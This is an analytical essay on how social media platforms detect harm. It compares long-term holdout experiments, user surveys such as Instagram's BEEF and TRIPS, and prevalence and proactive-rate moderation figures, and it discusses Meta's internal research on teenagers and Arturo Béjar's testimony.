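Instagram reduced its notifications without waiting a year. A system that sends whatever people are likely to click on will send many notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead selects the notifications that most change what a user does. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications than with the click model, and engagement did not decline. Longer testing would not have fixed the click model, because it predicted clicks rather than the effect of sending a notification.

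Features designed to draw attention can have lasting benefits, at least by the firm's own measures. Sigerson and colleagues report that at Pinterest, badges alerting users to something new raised daily active users by 7 percent at first. In an experiment that lasted more than a year, the gain shrank to 2.5 percent. A team that took the steep early decline as a warning would have removed a feature that was still increasing daily use.

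### Worse search results and trashier feeds

Reversals are rare overall, but they cluster in certain areas, including content quality. Bing had already learned from a bug that bad search results can raise both queries and revenue. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports the effects of deliberately making search results worse.

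For 47 days in early 2011, about half of 2.2 million users got results from an older, less sophisticated ranking model. Someone who searched for "yahoo email" saw Yahoo's homepage first, then a how-to article and a Wikipedia page, instead of the mail site. Despite the worse results, sessions per user rose for the first three days. They then declined, but the difference from the control group took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

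Other measures moved on the first day. Users typed over 2 percent more distinct queries per session, and the share of successful queries, in which the user clicked on a result and stayed there for more than 30 seconds, dropped. When queries rise and the success rate falls, people are probably searching again because they did not find what they wanted.

The damage was small on average, partly because many searches still had the same top three results. Song and colleagues looked separately at about 5,000 users in the treated group who first got bad results after the third week. These users' daily sessions fell by about 5 percent within days, and by 20 percent at the worst point, compared with similar users in the control group. They also began to use the search engine for easier tasks. Searches for a particular website, such as Facebook or Amazon, rose from around 40 percent of their queries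 to as much as 64 percent.

Song and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a user would search more or less the following week. The user's past number of sessions predicted this barely better than chance. Clicks helped a lot, and a model with the full set of measures was correct about 72 percent of the time. This is a useful exception to what industry specialists often find, which is that a target metric's short-run value is the best predictor of its later value. However, predicting one person's next week is a different task from predicting how a change will affect everyone. The researchers advised against celebrating early gains too soon.

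Facebook ran a similar experiment on its feed for much longer. Its "minimal integrity holdout" gave a random group of users fewer of the ranking rules that push down low-quality posts. The rules that mattered most targeted clickbait and ad farms, which are websites that exist mainly to show ads. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active.

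So an ordinary one-month test would have favored dropping the rules. Facebook already applied them to everyone else, so it had chosen quality before the two-year result was in. Cunningham and colleagues take the first reading from a leaked internal document and the second from a book published in 2023. With only these two readings, the effect could have changed sign at any point in the 23 months between them. The case therefore shows that the short-term metrics were wrong, but not how soon anyone could have known.

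YouTube saw a faster recovery when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but it had recovered by three months and then rose relative to a holdout group. The company had made a larger change of the same kind in 2012, when it began ranking videos to maximize a mixture of clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention increased in the long term. Both accounts come from a YouTube executive, who was unlikely to publicize a quality change that never benefited the company.

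Some early gains reverse within two weeks, and a team can see this by looking at each day's results separately. When Pinterest removed the component that keeps its home feed varied, users saved more posts on the first day, but the effect had turned negative by the second week, according to a Pinterest post quoted by sysdesign-wiki. Averaging the results over a short test could have hidden the change.

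*Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes how a Microsoft team caught a misleading gain this way on msn.com. The test changed the mail button, and the early clicks came partly from confusion. Users gradually learned what the button now did and stopped clicking it. In this case the falling daily curve served as a timely warning, and the team ended the test midway because they expected the change to annoy users.

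### Experiments that removed ads

The Google and Pandora results suggest that ads wear users out. Other long experiments are more favorable to ads. Since 2013, Facebook has kept a random 0.5 percent of its users nearly ad-free from the day they sign up. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 53,166 users, some with ads and some without, in 13 countries in the spring of 2022. The survey offered each person between $5 and $100, or the equivalent, to stop using Facebook for a month. People knew that the company might act on their answer, so they had a reason to be honest.

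The typical user without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the typical user with ads wanted $31.04. The 91-cent gap was not statistically significant. The study would probably have detected a gap of $3.18 or more, so if ads reduce Facebook's value to the typical user, it is probably by less than 10 percent. Users with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on the platform, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this may only be because ads led them to other sites.

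Most of the researchers on the study worked for Meta at the time. In slides on the study, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the two groups had been on Facebook for similar lengths of time. They therefore dismiss the concern that people who hated the ads had already left, which would make the remaining users look content. A more serious limit is that the experiment compares normal ads with almost none, so it cannot show what happens if Facebook doubles its ad load, which is closer to the decision a team under pressure for revenue would face.

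In one search engine experiment, users seemed to like seeing more ads. Sahni and Zhang (2020) studied 3.3 million US users in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages*. For two months, half of them saw fewer ads in the most prominent positions. According to Stanford's business school, the search engine had raised its quality threshold just enough to move 17 percent of those ads to the side of the page. Users who saw more ads in the prominent positions searched more and returned for more sessions, and the difference persisted after the experiment ended.

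People also returned more often, which matters because more searching alone would prove little, since Bing's users also searched more when the results were bad. The lasting difference resembles what Google looks for in a post-period. Sahni and Zhang suggest that newer websites are more likely to advertise, so ads can help people find sites that the ordinary results miss. The ads had also passed the engine's existing quality threshold, so the result fits with Google's finding that the effect of extra ads depends on how good they are.

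Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, tested the number and the quality of ads separately, without Facebook's involvement. They had 1,810 US Facebook users install a browser extension on their computers. For some users, the extension hid most ads. For others, it replaced each ad with one Facebook had chosen for somebody else, so they saw as many ads but less suitable ones.

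Hiding 82 percent of ads raised time on Facebook by only about 6 percent, and the effect stayed about the same over 19 weeks. Badly matched ads had no significant effect on time in the first six weeks, but reduced it by 13 percent over the longer period. Clicks on ads had already fallen sharply in those six weeks, so someone who knew to watch them would have had a warning while total time still looked fine.

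The sample was small, and up to half of the participants dropped out, though at similar rates in every group. The extension also worked only on computers, while many people use Facebook mainly on their phones. Even so, the estimate for hiding ads is close to those from the larger experiments. A 1 percent increase in ads reduced time spent by about 0.07 percent in the extension study, by about 0.09 percent in Facebook's holdout group, and by 0.07 percent at Pandora in the long run.

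The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people's reaction to ads amounts to harm, and less about how strong the reaction is. A platform that doubles its ads and loses 7 percent of the time users spend on it may be making a sensible trade, and the users may hardly mind. The case for early warning is stronger where ads get worse as well as more numerous, because the later losses at Google and in the extension study both came from poor ad quality.

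### Using slow experiments to choose quick signals

Long experiments are a poor way to detect harm early. Pandora needed more than a year to see the full effect of its ads, and if a firm has already launched a change and kept only a small holdout group off it, nearly all of its users are exposed to the harm until the result arrives. Long experiments are more useful for later decisions, because firms can use them to learn which quick measurements to trust. Google learned to look at ad quality, and Bing learned that query success falls on the first day, while the number of sessions takes two weeks to fall. A firm can then check those signals in short tests of changes that it will never follow for a year.

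A lesson from a long-running experiment, like a surrogate index, holds only for changes similar to the ones studied, which is why Google's model did not apply to new page designs.

The experiments have technical weaknesses that grow with their length. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, lists unstable cookies and survivorship bias among them. A cookie is a small file that a website uses to recognize a browser. When people delete it, the site treats them as new users and may put them in the other group, which makes the groups harder to compare. Survivorship bias arises when a team measures only the users who are still there. If extra ads drive away the most impatient tenth of listeners, those who remain can look happy. Goli and colleagues avoided this by counting everyone who had been in the experiment, including people who had stopped listening.

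It can also be hard to tell what caused the result. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments make successive changes, and that ranking systems keep learning from new data even if nobody changes them. Facebook's minimal integrity holdout removed several quality rules together, so the drop in activity after two years cannot be attributed to any one of them. Holdouts also require the firm to maintain an outdated version and withhold improvements from the people assigned to it.

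The most important limitation of these experiments is that they compare one group of users with another, so they miss effects shared by both groups and effects on anyone outside them. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment on users cannot capture how advertisers and publishers respond. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about long tests of chronological feeds, which measured effects on viewers but not on the people who post. People who never use the platform are in neither group, so the experiments also miss any harm to them.

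Suppose a platform stops rewarding clickbait for 1 percent of its users. Publishers will keep writing it for the other 99 percent, so the test measures the effect of hiding clickbait but not the effect of publishers no longer producing it. The full benefit could be much larger than the measured one. Similarly, if a new ranking formula rewards outrage, a small test will end before creators have learned to supply more of it.

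## What user surveys caught that engagement data did not

Even a two-year experiment usually records only what people did, not whether they were glad they did it. To find that out, a platform has to survey them. Item-level surveys cover a single post, video or comment, while user-level surveys cover a person's overall experience or attitudes.

### Asking about a single post

Users choose whether to like a post, and a small fraction of them often account for most likes. Platforms show surveys about individual posts at random, so the answers also cover posts that nobody liked or complained about. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey by Meta researchers in which the question could follow any video in the feed, including one the user had just skipped.

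At TikTok, surveys cover fewer than one in ten thousand video views, and some users are much more willing to respond than others, so the people who answer are not a random sample of those asked. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by estimating how likely each user was to answer and weighting each answer by one over that probability. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 keen users, half of whom answer, and 1,000 reluctant users, a tenth of whom answer. If 4 percent of the keen respondents and 12 percent of the reluctant ones call a video inappropriate, the raw figure is 32 out of 600, or 5.3 percent. Counting each keen respondent twice and each reluctant one ten times gives 8 percent.

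In one TikTok test, a new ranking model reduced the rate of survey complaints about sexual content by 1.44 percent before this correction and 3.9 percent after it. The new model apparently helped most among people who rarely answer surveys. The correction can still fail if the few reluctant users who respond differ from those who never do. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may tap an answer at random.

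Survey wording also changes the results. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had often found significant differences between asking users whether a post made them angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get users to give ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good" and four grades of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

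A firm can also search for a survey question that gives the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Comparing a new question with older measures is a reasonable way to test it, but if the question was chosen because it agreed with those measures, the agreement isn't independent evidence that they were right.

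Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions, each with 59,000 to 76,000 answers: whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched the user's interests, and how likely the user was to return for more like it. Without survey data, their model was right 78 percent of the time about whether someone would come back the next day. Adding the answers about returning raised this to 83 percent, while the answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

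That is a good reason to ask about returning if the goal is to forecast retention, but not if the goal is to detect harm. A teenager who hates how much time she spends on an app but can't stop will truthfully answer that she is likely to return. The question about time may be more useful for early warning because it measures something that the next day's visits don't.

### Predicting everyone's answers

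Because survey answers are so sparse, platforms use them to train models that predict how each user would answer about each post. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4 percent of the variation. They are a poor guide to one person's reaction to one post, but a ranking system that uses them billions of times can still shift the whole feed toward posts that people rate more highly.

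Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's older rules identified a short video as a real match for a user's interests, they were right only 48.3 percent of the time. A model trained on survey answers was right 63.2 percent of the time. In tests with over ten million users, adding the model to the ranking reduced low survey ratings by 6.84 percent and increased engagement by 5.2 percent.

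Once a platform ranks by predicted survey answers, it is optimizing for those predictions as well as for engagement. Meta builds its survey model on its main ranking model's engagement predictions, so a new kind of video that people watch eagerly and then resent might score well on both. New survey answers from randomly chosen users would reveal the problem if the company keeps collecting them and examines them separately from the predictions. Several platforms also found that a single model worked better for some subjects than others, so good average accuracy can hide poor predictions about politics.

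### Popular posts that users thought were bad

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the closer a post came to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engaged with it, even when they said afterwards that they didn't like it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) disputes his description of this pattern as natural, because ranking systems encourage creators to make whatever gets engagement. Either way, the company already knew that its surveys and its engagement data could conflict.

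In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to call them "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12 percent, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Although the survey question did not mention accuracy, users' answers were evidently related to it.

That year Facebook also found that users were more likely to rate posts "bad for the world" if they had the highest reach, especially those in the top 1 or 2 percent, than if they were average posts. This may be partly because widely shared posts reach strangers, who are harder to please than the author's friends. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that some employees were still alarmed.

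A team at Facebook trained a model to find posts that users would call bad for the world and rank them lower. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. The results were "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", according to an internal summary. In a second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, which left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions. Facebook approved this version.

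Staff therefore read the survey as a warning, and the company acted on it as far as it could without losing visits. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The early drop in sessions also doesn't prove that Facebook would have lost users in the long run with the stronger version, since YouTube's watch time recovered after it demoted trashy videos.

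### Complaints move more than visits

Users can also object without a survey, for instance by clicking the small X in the corner of a Facebook post. Such feedback is scarce. In a 2022 Facebook analysis, people used negative reactions only about 0.5 percent as often as positive ones. But when the company used a model of this feedback in its ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 percent and viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10 percent less common.

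Groups can abuse these buttons, unlike a random survey, by reporting posts they want to suppress. Some platforms limit how much such complaints count. Facebook found that an account's total negative reactions from a diverse set of users were a good indicator of whether it posted low-quality content.

Complaints can also respond to a change much more clearly than retention does. In a 14-day test of the model built on the question about returning, Bakhshi and colleagues measured a 0.030 percent rise in sessions per user, barely larger than the margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36 percent, about twelve times its margin of error of 0.11. At TikTok, a survey-based model reduced dislikes by 2.27 percent and reports by 1.47 percent in one test, but raised retention by only 0.01 percent in a longer experiment.

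Both changes were improvements. If a harmful change has the opposite effects, complaints will rise clearly while any loss of retention is still too small to distinguish from chance.

### What people remember from the past week

Facebook's Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) asked people on Facebook and Instagram whether they had come across problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. An Instagram memo called the survey "our north star, ground-truth measurement".

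In surveys from May 2020, 19.3 percent of Instagram users and 17.6 percent of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. These figures come from a complaint by 33 US states, described in Business Insider's *Meta 'misled' the public* (2023). Yet Meta publicly reported that hate speech made up 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views from July to September of that year. The states accused Meta of misleading the public, and Meta answered that the surveys did not measure prevalence.

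Meta was right about that, and both figures could be accurate. If one view in a thousand is of hate speech, someone who sees 200 posts in a week has this chance of seeing at least one hateful post:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent

Prevalence measures the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules, while the TRIPS survey measures how many people say they have come across a problem. A manager who saw only prevalence could easily underestimate how many users the problem reached.

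The two measures also use different definitions. Users may call a post hateful when the rules allow it, or forget a post that broke the rules. But they also recognize harassment that an outside labeler would miss, such as an innocent-looking message from someone who has been bothering them for months. A note released by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023) describes TRIPS results as within range of those from BEEF, a later survey of bad experiences on Instagram.

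Surveys can also measure how bad an experience was. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent product changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, though they had not reduced the number of people who reported it.

### Why well-being scores rarely warn in time

Platforms have also asked users about life satisfaction, political polarization and whether they think the company cares about them. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move these broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.

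Effects this small require very large samples. For a comparison between two equal groups, with the usual 5 percent significance test and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of answers needed is

answers per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 takes about 157,000. If only one person in twenty answers, the platform must put the question to more than 3 million people in each group to detect the smaller effect.

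Small effects can still add up. If a platform launches 100 changes that each lower well-being by 0.005 standard deviations, and the effects accumulate, the total loss is half a standard deviation, which is large. But to detect any one of these effects before launch, the platform would need about 628,000 survey answers per group. A Facebook document from 2020 described the company's measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

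A platform as a whole may affect well-being even when a ranking test shows no effect, because both groups in the test use the platform. Allcott (2019) reports a randomized experiment in which people who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections had higher subjective well-being.

Survey questions about specific experiences can reveal benefits that questions about general well-being miss. One platform at the workshop said that it was possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but quite difficult to increase their general well-being. Instagram got a similar result when it hid like counts on posts. Negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) fell by about 2 percent, but general well-being did not change.

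### Instagram's research on teenage girls

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported findings from Instagram's internal research. Researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Top executives reviewed the research, and staff cited it in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg.

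In March 2021, an internal Instagram analysis found that teenagers, especially the youngest, were "retaining well", according to *Research on Instagram and teens*, a summary of the leaked studies by the campaign group Fairplay. The analysts were worried that teenagers were spending more time on TikTok and posting less. Meanwhile, some teenagers were telling Instagram's researchers that they wanted to use the app less but felt unable to stop.

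The company replied through its head of research. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, pointed out that the "one in three" were girls who had reported body image issues, not all teenage girls. On the other 11 issues in the survey, more of the affected girls said that Instagram made things better than said it made them worse. The reply gave these percentages, except that the last figure for body image is what remains after the other two:

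| Issue the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| Anxiety | 40 | 48 | 12 |
| Loneliness | 51 | 36 | 13 |
| Sadness | 57 | 34 | 9 |

Raychoudhury also objected that a slide about teenagers blaming Instagram for anxiety and depression came from focus groups of only 40 people, who were already struggling with such problems. None of the research measured cause and effect.

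The correction about the "one in three" is fair, though the newspaper had briefly mentioned that the research concerned girls with body image problems. But even among those girls, more felt worse than felt better, by about three to two. Comfort for lonely girls doesn't cancel that harm. The caveat about causes applies equally to the favorable answers, since a girl who credits Instagram with easing her loneliness may be as mistaken as one who blames it for her anxiety.

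The complaint about small samples doesn't apply to all of the research. Fairplay traces the "one in three" finding to a survey of 22,410 users of various ages. In February 2021, the company surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries, and 37 percent of teenage girls said they often or always saw posts that made them feel worse about their bodies or appearance, compared with 26 percent of all users.

An earlier survey linked about 100,000 people's answers to data on what they did and saw on Instagram. People who saw more celebrities in their main feed reported more negative comparison, while those who saw more celebrities in Stories, where posts are less polished, reported less. This gave the company something specific to test, and in March 2021 its researchers recommended showing less celebrity content about fashion, beauty and relationships. Wells and colleagues quote an employee who asked in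 response whether Instagram wasn't mostly about that kind of content.

### Linking teenagers' answers to their feeds

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then manually reviewed a sample of the posts they saw over three months and compared these with each teenager's answers. Reuters described the unpublished study in October 2025, in a story that Deccan Chronicle ran in full as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

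For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, 10.5 percent of the content they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that judged body types or prominently displayed chests or thighs, compared with 3.3 percent for the others. Provocative material in general, including risky behavior, cruelty and suffering, made up 27 percent of what the first group saw, compared with 13.6 percent for the others.

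Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5 percent of the "sensitive" content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers, a category that includes more than posts related to eating disorders. The researchers did not find this very surprising, because Meta had only recently begun work on an algorithm to detect such material. Meta had designed the existing tools to catch rule violations, and its rules allowed this content, so even a perfectly accurate count of rule-breaking views would not have included it.

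The researchers wrote that they could not establish the direction of causation. The posts may have made teenagers feel worse, or teenagers who already felt bad may have sought them out. A third factor, such as heavy use of the app, could have contributed to both. Still, the teenagers who reported the most distress were seeing about three times as much of this material. Even if their own searches and clicks explain all of the difference, the company would have reason to ask whether its recommender should keep supplying more.

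Meta could test whether the posts cause harm by showing fewer of them to randomly chosen teenagers and later asking both groups the same question. About a fifth of those surveyed often felt bad. Detecting a fall from 20 to 18 percent would take about 6,000 answers per group, which is feasible for Instagram. Meta's spokesman said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding and improving its products, and that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025.

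The average across all 1,149 teenagers was about 4.7 percent, less than half the level in the group that often felt bad. Surveys are most useful when a platform looks for groups like this one and asks them about a specific experience. If a change harms a tenth of users by 0.1 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting the harm then takes about 157,000 answers per comparison group in a survey of all users, but about 1,570 in a survey of the affected tenth.

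The platform must first know whom to ask, and Instagram's researchers told Wells and colleagues that they struggled to identify the users at greatest risk. A platform could start by looking at what people have already seen. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce viewing of "unhealthy" content among the 5 percent of users most exposed to it, rather than for the average user.

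## Counts of harmful posts and scam advertisements

YouTube wanted to find its most exposed users. Platforms' main moderation figures are little help with this because they are averages over all users. The best known is prevalence, which platforms estimate by having reviewers label a random sample of views. YouTube publishes a similar figure called the violative view rate.

Because the sample consists of views, a post that a million people saw counts a million times as much as one that a single person saw. That makes sense if the harm comes from seeing the post. But violations are rare, so the sample has to be very large. In October 2021, Facebook estimated that about 5 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. A sample of 10,000 views would contain about five views of hate speech, but chance alone could easily make it two or eight. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5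 to 6 per 10,000 from one quarter to the next, Facebook would need to label roughly 860,000 views each quarter. Firms can label fewer views if they sample more heavily from posts that software flags as likely violations and then adjust the estimate for the uneven sampling.

Even a precise average can hide a lot of harm to a few users. Suppose prevalence is 0.05 percent and each user sees 500 posts a week. The average user then sees 0.25 harmful posts a week, or about one a month. But the same prevalence could mean that 1 percent of users each see 25 harmful posts a week and everyone else sees none.

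The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, made a similar objection when Facebook was reporting 10 or 11 views of hate speech per 10,000 views of content. According to Fortune (2020), the group said the figure did not account for algorithms that show more hate speech to people who already look for it. It also estimated that total views of hate speech could be as high as 10 billion a week. Facebook replied that nobody should use prevalence to draw conclusions about the average user's experience. That is good advice, but it leaves the public without any figure for what heavily exposed users see.

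Prevalence can also fall without any reduction in harm. If an app adds harmless short videos, and people then see 1,000 items a week instead of 500 but the same number of hateful posts, prevalence halves.

### How software can find 97 percent of removals and miss most hate speech

The 97 percent that Facebook reported for hate speech is its proactive rate, up from 23.6 percent when the company first published it. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of hate speech that the company removes:

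proactive rate = posts removed before anyone reported them ÷ all posts removed

removal share = all posts removed ÷ all rule-breaking posts

A hateful post that stays up lowers the removal share but has no effect on the proactive rate.

In mid-2019, a senior Facebook engineer wrote internally that automated systems removed posts responsible for only 2 percent of the views of rule-breaking hate speech, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, an extract from a Wall Street Journal story. He thought it would be very hard to get beyond 10 to 20 percent without a major change of strategy. In March 2021, another team estimated the share at 3 to 5 percent for hate speech and 0.6 percent for violence and incitement.

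In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane quotes a memo that has the same figures but refers to the share of hate speech posted, so it is unclear whether the staff were counting posts or views. The difference could matter a lot, because a few posts can account for most views.

Kissane also shows how the internal and public figures can both be true. If people post 2,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 5 percent of them, 100 come down. If software found 95 of those and users reported the other 5, the proactive rate is 95 percent, even though 1,900 messages stay up.

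The proactive rate can rise because enforcement has got worse. Suppose software finds 95 hateful posts and reviewers remove another 55 after complaints. The proactive rate is 95 out of 150, or 63 percent. If the company then cuts the time reviewers spend on complaints, so that they remove only 5, the rate rises to 95 percent although a third fewer posts come down. According to the leaked documents, Facebook did something like this in 2019. It reduced the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that lowered the number of complaints, which inflated the software's apparent success.

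Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone answered that the leaked percentages covered only automatic removals and left out posts that reviewers took down or the company demoted. He would not say how much hate speech the company demoted, according to Daily Maverick. Facebook also argued that it sets a high bar for automatic deletion because software can mistake posts that condemn hate speech, or describe experiencing it, for hate speech.

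Demoting hateful posts reduces how often people see them, so prevalence could fall by almost half in three quarters, as Facebook reported, even if most of those posts stayed on the site. But the accounts behind demoted posts went unpunished and could post again. Outsiders could have seen how much the company depended on demotion if they had known the share of hate speech it removed. Staff had a first estimate of that share more than two years before the leak made it public.

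### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

All these figures count only posts that break a rule. Arturo Béjar, an engineer who ran Facebook's user safety work from 2009 to 2015, thought this was their main problem. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Béjar (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that even before he left, the company knew that well over 90 percent of the problems people reported did not technically break its rules. In half of the cases teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider. If that is right, a platform could remove every rule-breaking post and most of the distress would remain.

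Béjar returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. In November 2020, he and his colleagues proposed that Instagram set targets for reducing bad experiences as users defined them. Béjar (2023) recalls in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* that the company did not adopt the whole plan but gave the team more resources. This led to the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) and an accompanying survey.

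Instagram (2024) described the survey's design in slides that later became a court exhibit. The survey ran from June 27 to July 8, 2021, and covered 22 problems, including bullying, unwanted sexual advances and self-harm. Almost 240,000 users took part, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. To keep the survey short, Instagram asked each person about five problems chosen at random. People could answer that something had happened in the last seven days, that it had happened longer ago, or that it had never happened. Without the middle option, people who want to mention an older incident may say it happened this week. Anyone who reported a problem from the last seven days then answered questions about one such experience, including where in the app it happened and how long they felt bad.

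Instagram also gave the survey to a holdout group that had not received the team's product changes from the first half of 2021. People who had received the changes were less likely than this group to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, but more likely to worry about their data. The survey could therefore measure whether users noticed the company's safety work, which a count of removals cannot do.

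Overall, 51.6 percent of respondents had, in the past week, experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about. The full list of 22 problems included seeing too many ads, app crashes and not getting enough of an audience, so many of the experiences the 51.6 percent figure counts were merely annoying. The figure can also miss people who had a problem, because someone who had experienced only one of the 22 had less than a one in four chance of being asked about it. The figures for specific problems are more useful.

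The first figures Béjar received for users aged 13 to 15 were too high because they left out teenagers who had had no bad experiences. Among those with at least one, 24.4 percent had received unwanted sexual advances, 21.8 percent had been bullied and 39.4 percent had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts, all in the past week. According to the slides, 54.1 percent of the whole age group had had a bad experience. Multiplying 24.4 percent by 54.1 percent gives 13.2 percent, which matches the researchers' corrected figure of 13 percent for unwanted advances.

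The same correction lowers negative comparison to about 21 percent and bullying to about 12 percent. Girls aged 13 to 15 were nearly twice as likely as boys to report negative comparison (27.4 versus 14.6 percent), but boys were more likely to report being bullied (14.4 versus 8.6 percent).

The corrected figures were still far above anything in Meta's public reports. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), Afriday News' copy of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that 26 percent of users under 16 had a bad experience in the past week from witnessing hostility over someone's race, religion or identity. Facebook's figure for hate speech that autumn was 0.05 percent of views. As with the older TRIPS survey, both figures can be true, because a small share of views can reach many people.

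That explanation doesn't work for unwanted advances. Teenagers and adults who had received them said that 68.6 percent were in direct messages, which Meta's prevalence figures leave out. Strangers sent 93.8 percent of them. The number of strangers propositioning thirteen-year-olds in direct messages could have doubled without changing those figures.

### Who heard about the survey, and Meta's answer

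In September 2021, Béjar raised the problem with senior executives Chris Cox, Sheryl Sandberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. On October 5, he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, after checking the message with several colleagues. He wrote that 51 percent of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week, that 1 percent of those had reported it, and that 2 percent of the reports had led to a removal. At those rates, out of 10,000 people with a bad experience, 100 reported it and 2 got the content removed. Some of the others had no content to report because their bad experience was, for example, an app crash, but the slides show that people who had a bad experience most often blocked or muted the account, or closed Instagram.

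In the email, Béjar also asked what percentage of the content behind bad experiences broke the rules, and wrote that the company did not know. It could have found out with fairly little work by asking survey respondents to point to the post or message that upset them and having reviewers label a sample. The answer would have shown whether stricter enforcement could solve the problem or whether Instagram needed something else, such as a way for teenagers to say that a message was unwelcome.

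According to Béjar, Sandberg expressed sympathy for his daughter, who had received such messages, but offered no concrete ideas. Mosseri asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg never replied, which Béjar could not remember happening before. Béjar testified in November 2023 that, as far as he knew, teenagers still had no way to flag an Instagram conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances.

Béjar also blamed middle managers who had built their careers on small improvements in prevalence and did not want to hear that this approach wasn't working. Meta rejected this account. Afriday News reports that Stone called it absurd to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, and said the company acted on both. He also pointed out that the survey was worldwide and did not define an unwanted advance precisely.

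Meta is right that a company can use both methods. The objection about definitions is also fair, because "unwanted sexual advances" could mean anything from a clumsy compliment to a demand for nude photos. This vagueness makes it hard to tell how serious the incidents behind the 13 percent figure were, but the company could investigate that using the follow-up questions about emotions. The vague wording is a weak reason for leaving private messages out of the main measure of safety.

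One survey cannot show whether a problem is getting worse, so the first round's value as a warning depended on how high its numbers were. The team planned a second round for December 2021, which would have begun to show a trend. Executives had the first round's results by October 2021, and the public learned of them two years later.

In August 2026, Béjar was the first witness at a federal trial in Oakland, California, in which several states accused Meta of designing its platforms to hook young users and misleading the public about safety. He told jurors that Meta's monitoring was flawed because it focused on the prevalence of rule-breaking content rather than on how much harm people experienced. He also read out his email to Cox about this gap, according to *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial* (Gulf Times, 2026). *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark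 trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that he described a company culture that put user numbers ahead of child safety.

Meta argued that Béjar's opinions went beyond the scope of his job there, and had tried to prevent him from testifying because he had deleted messages to former colleagues. The judge let him testify. Béjar is now a committed critic of Meta, but the survey slides and the 2021 email predate the lawsuits and support his account of what the company knew. His account of how each executive reacted depends more on his own testimony.

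### Scam ads at Meta

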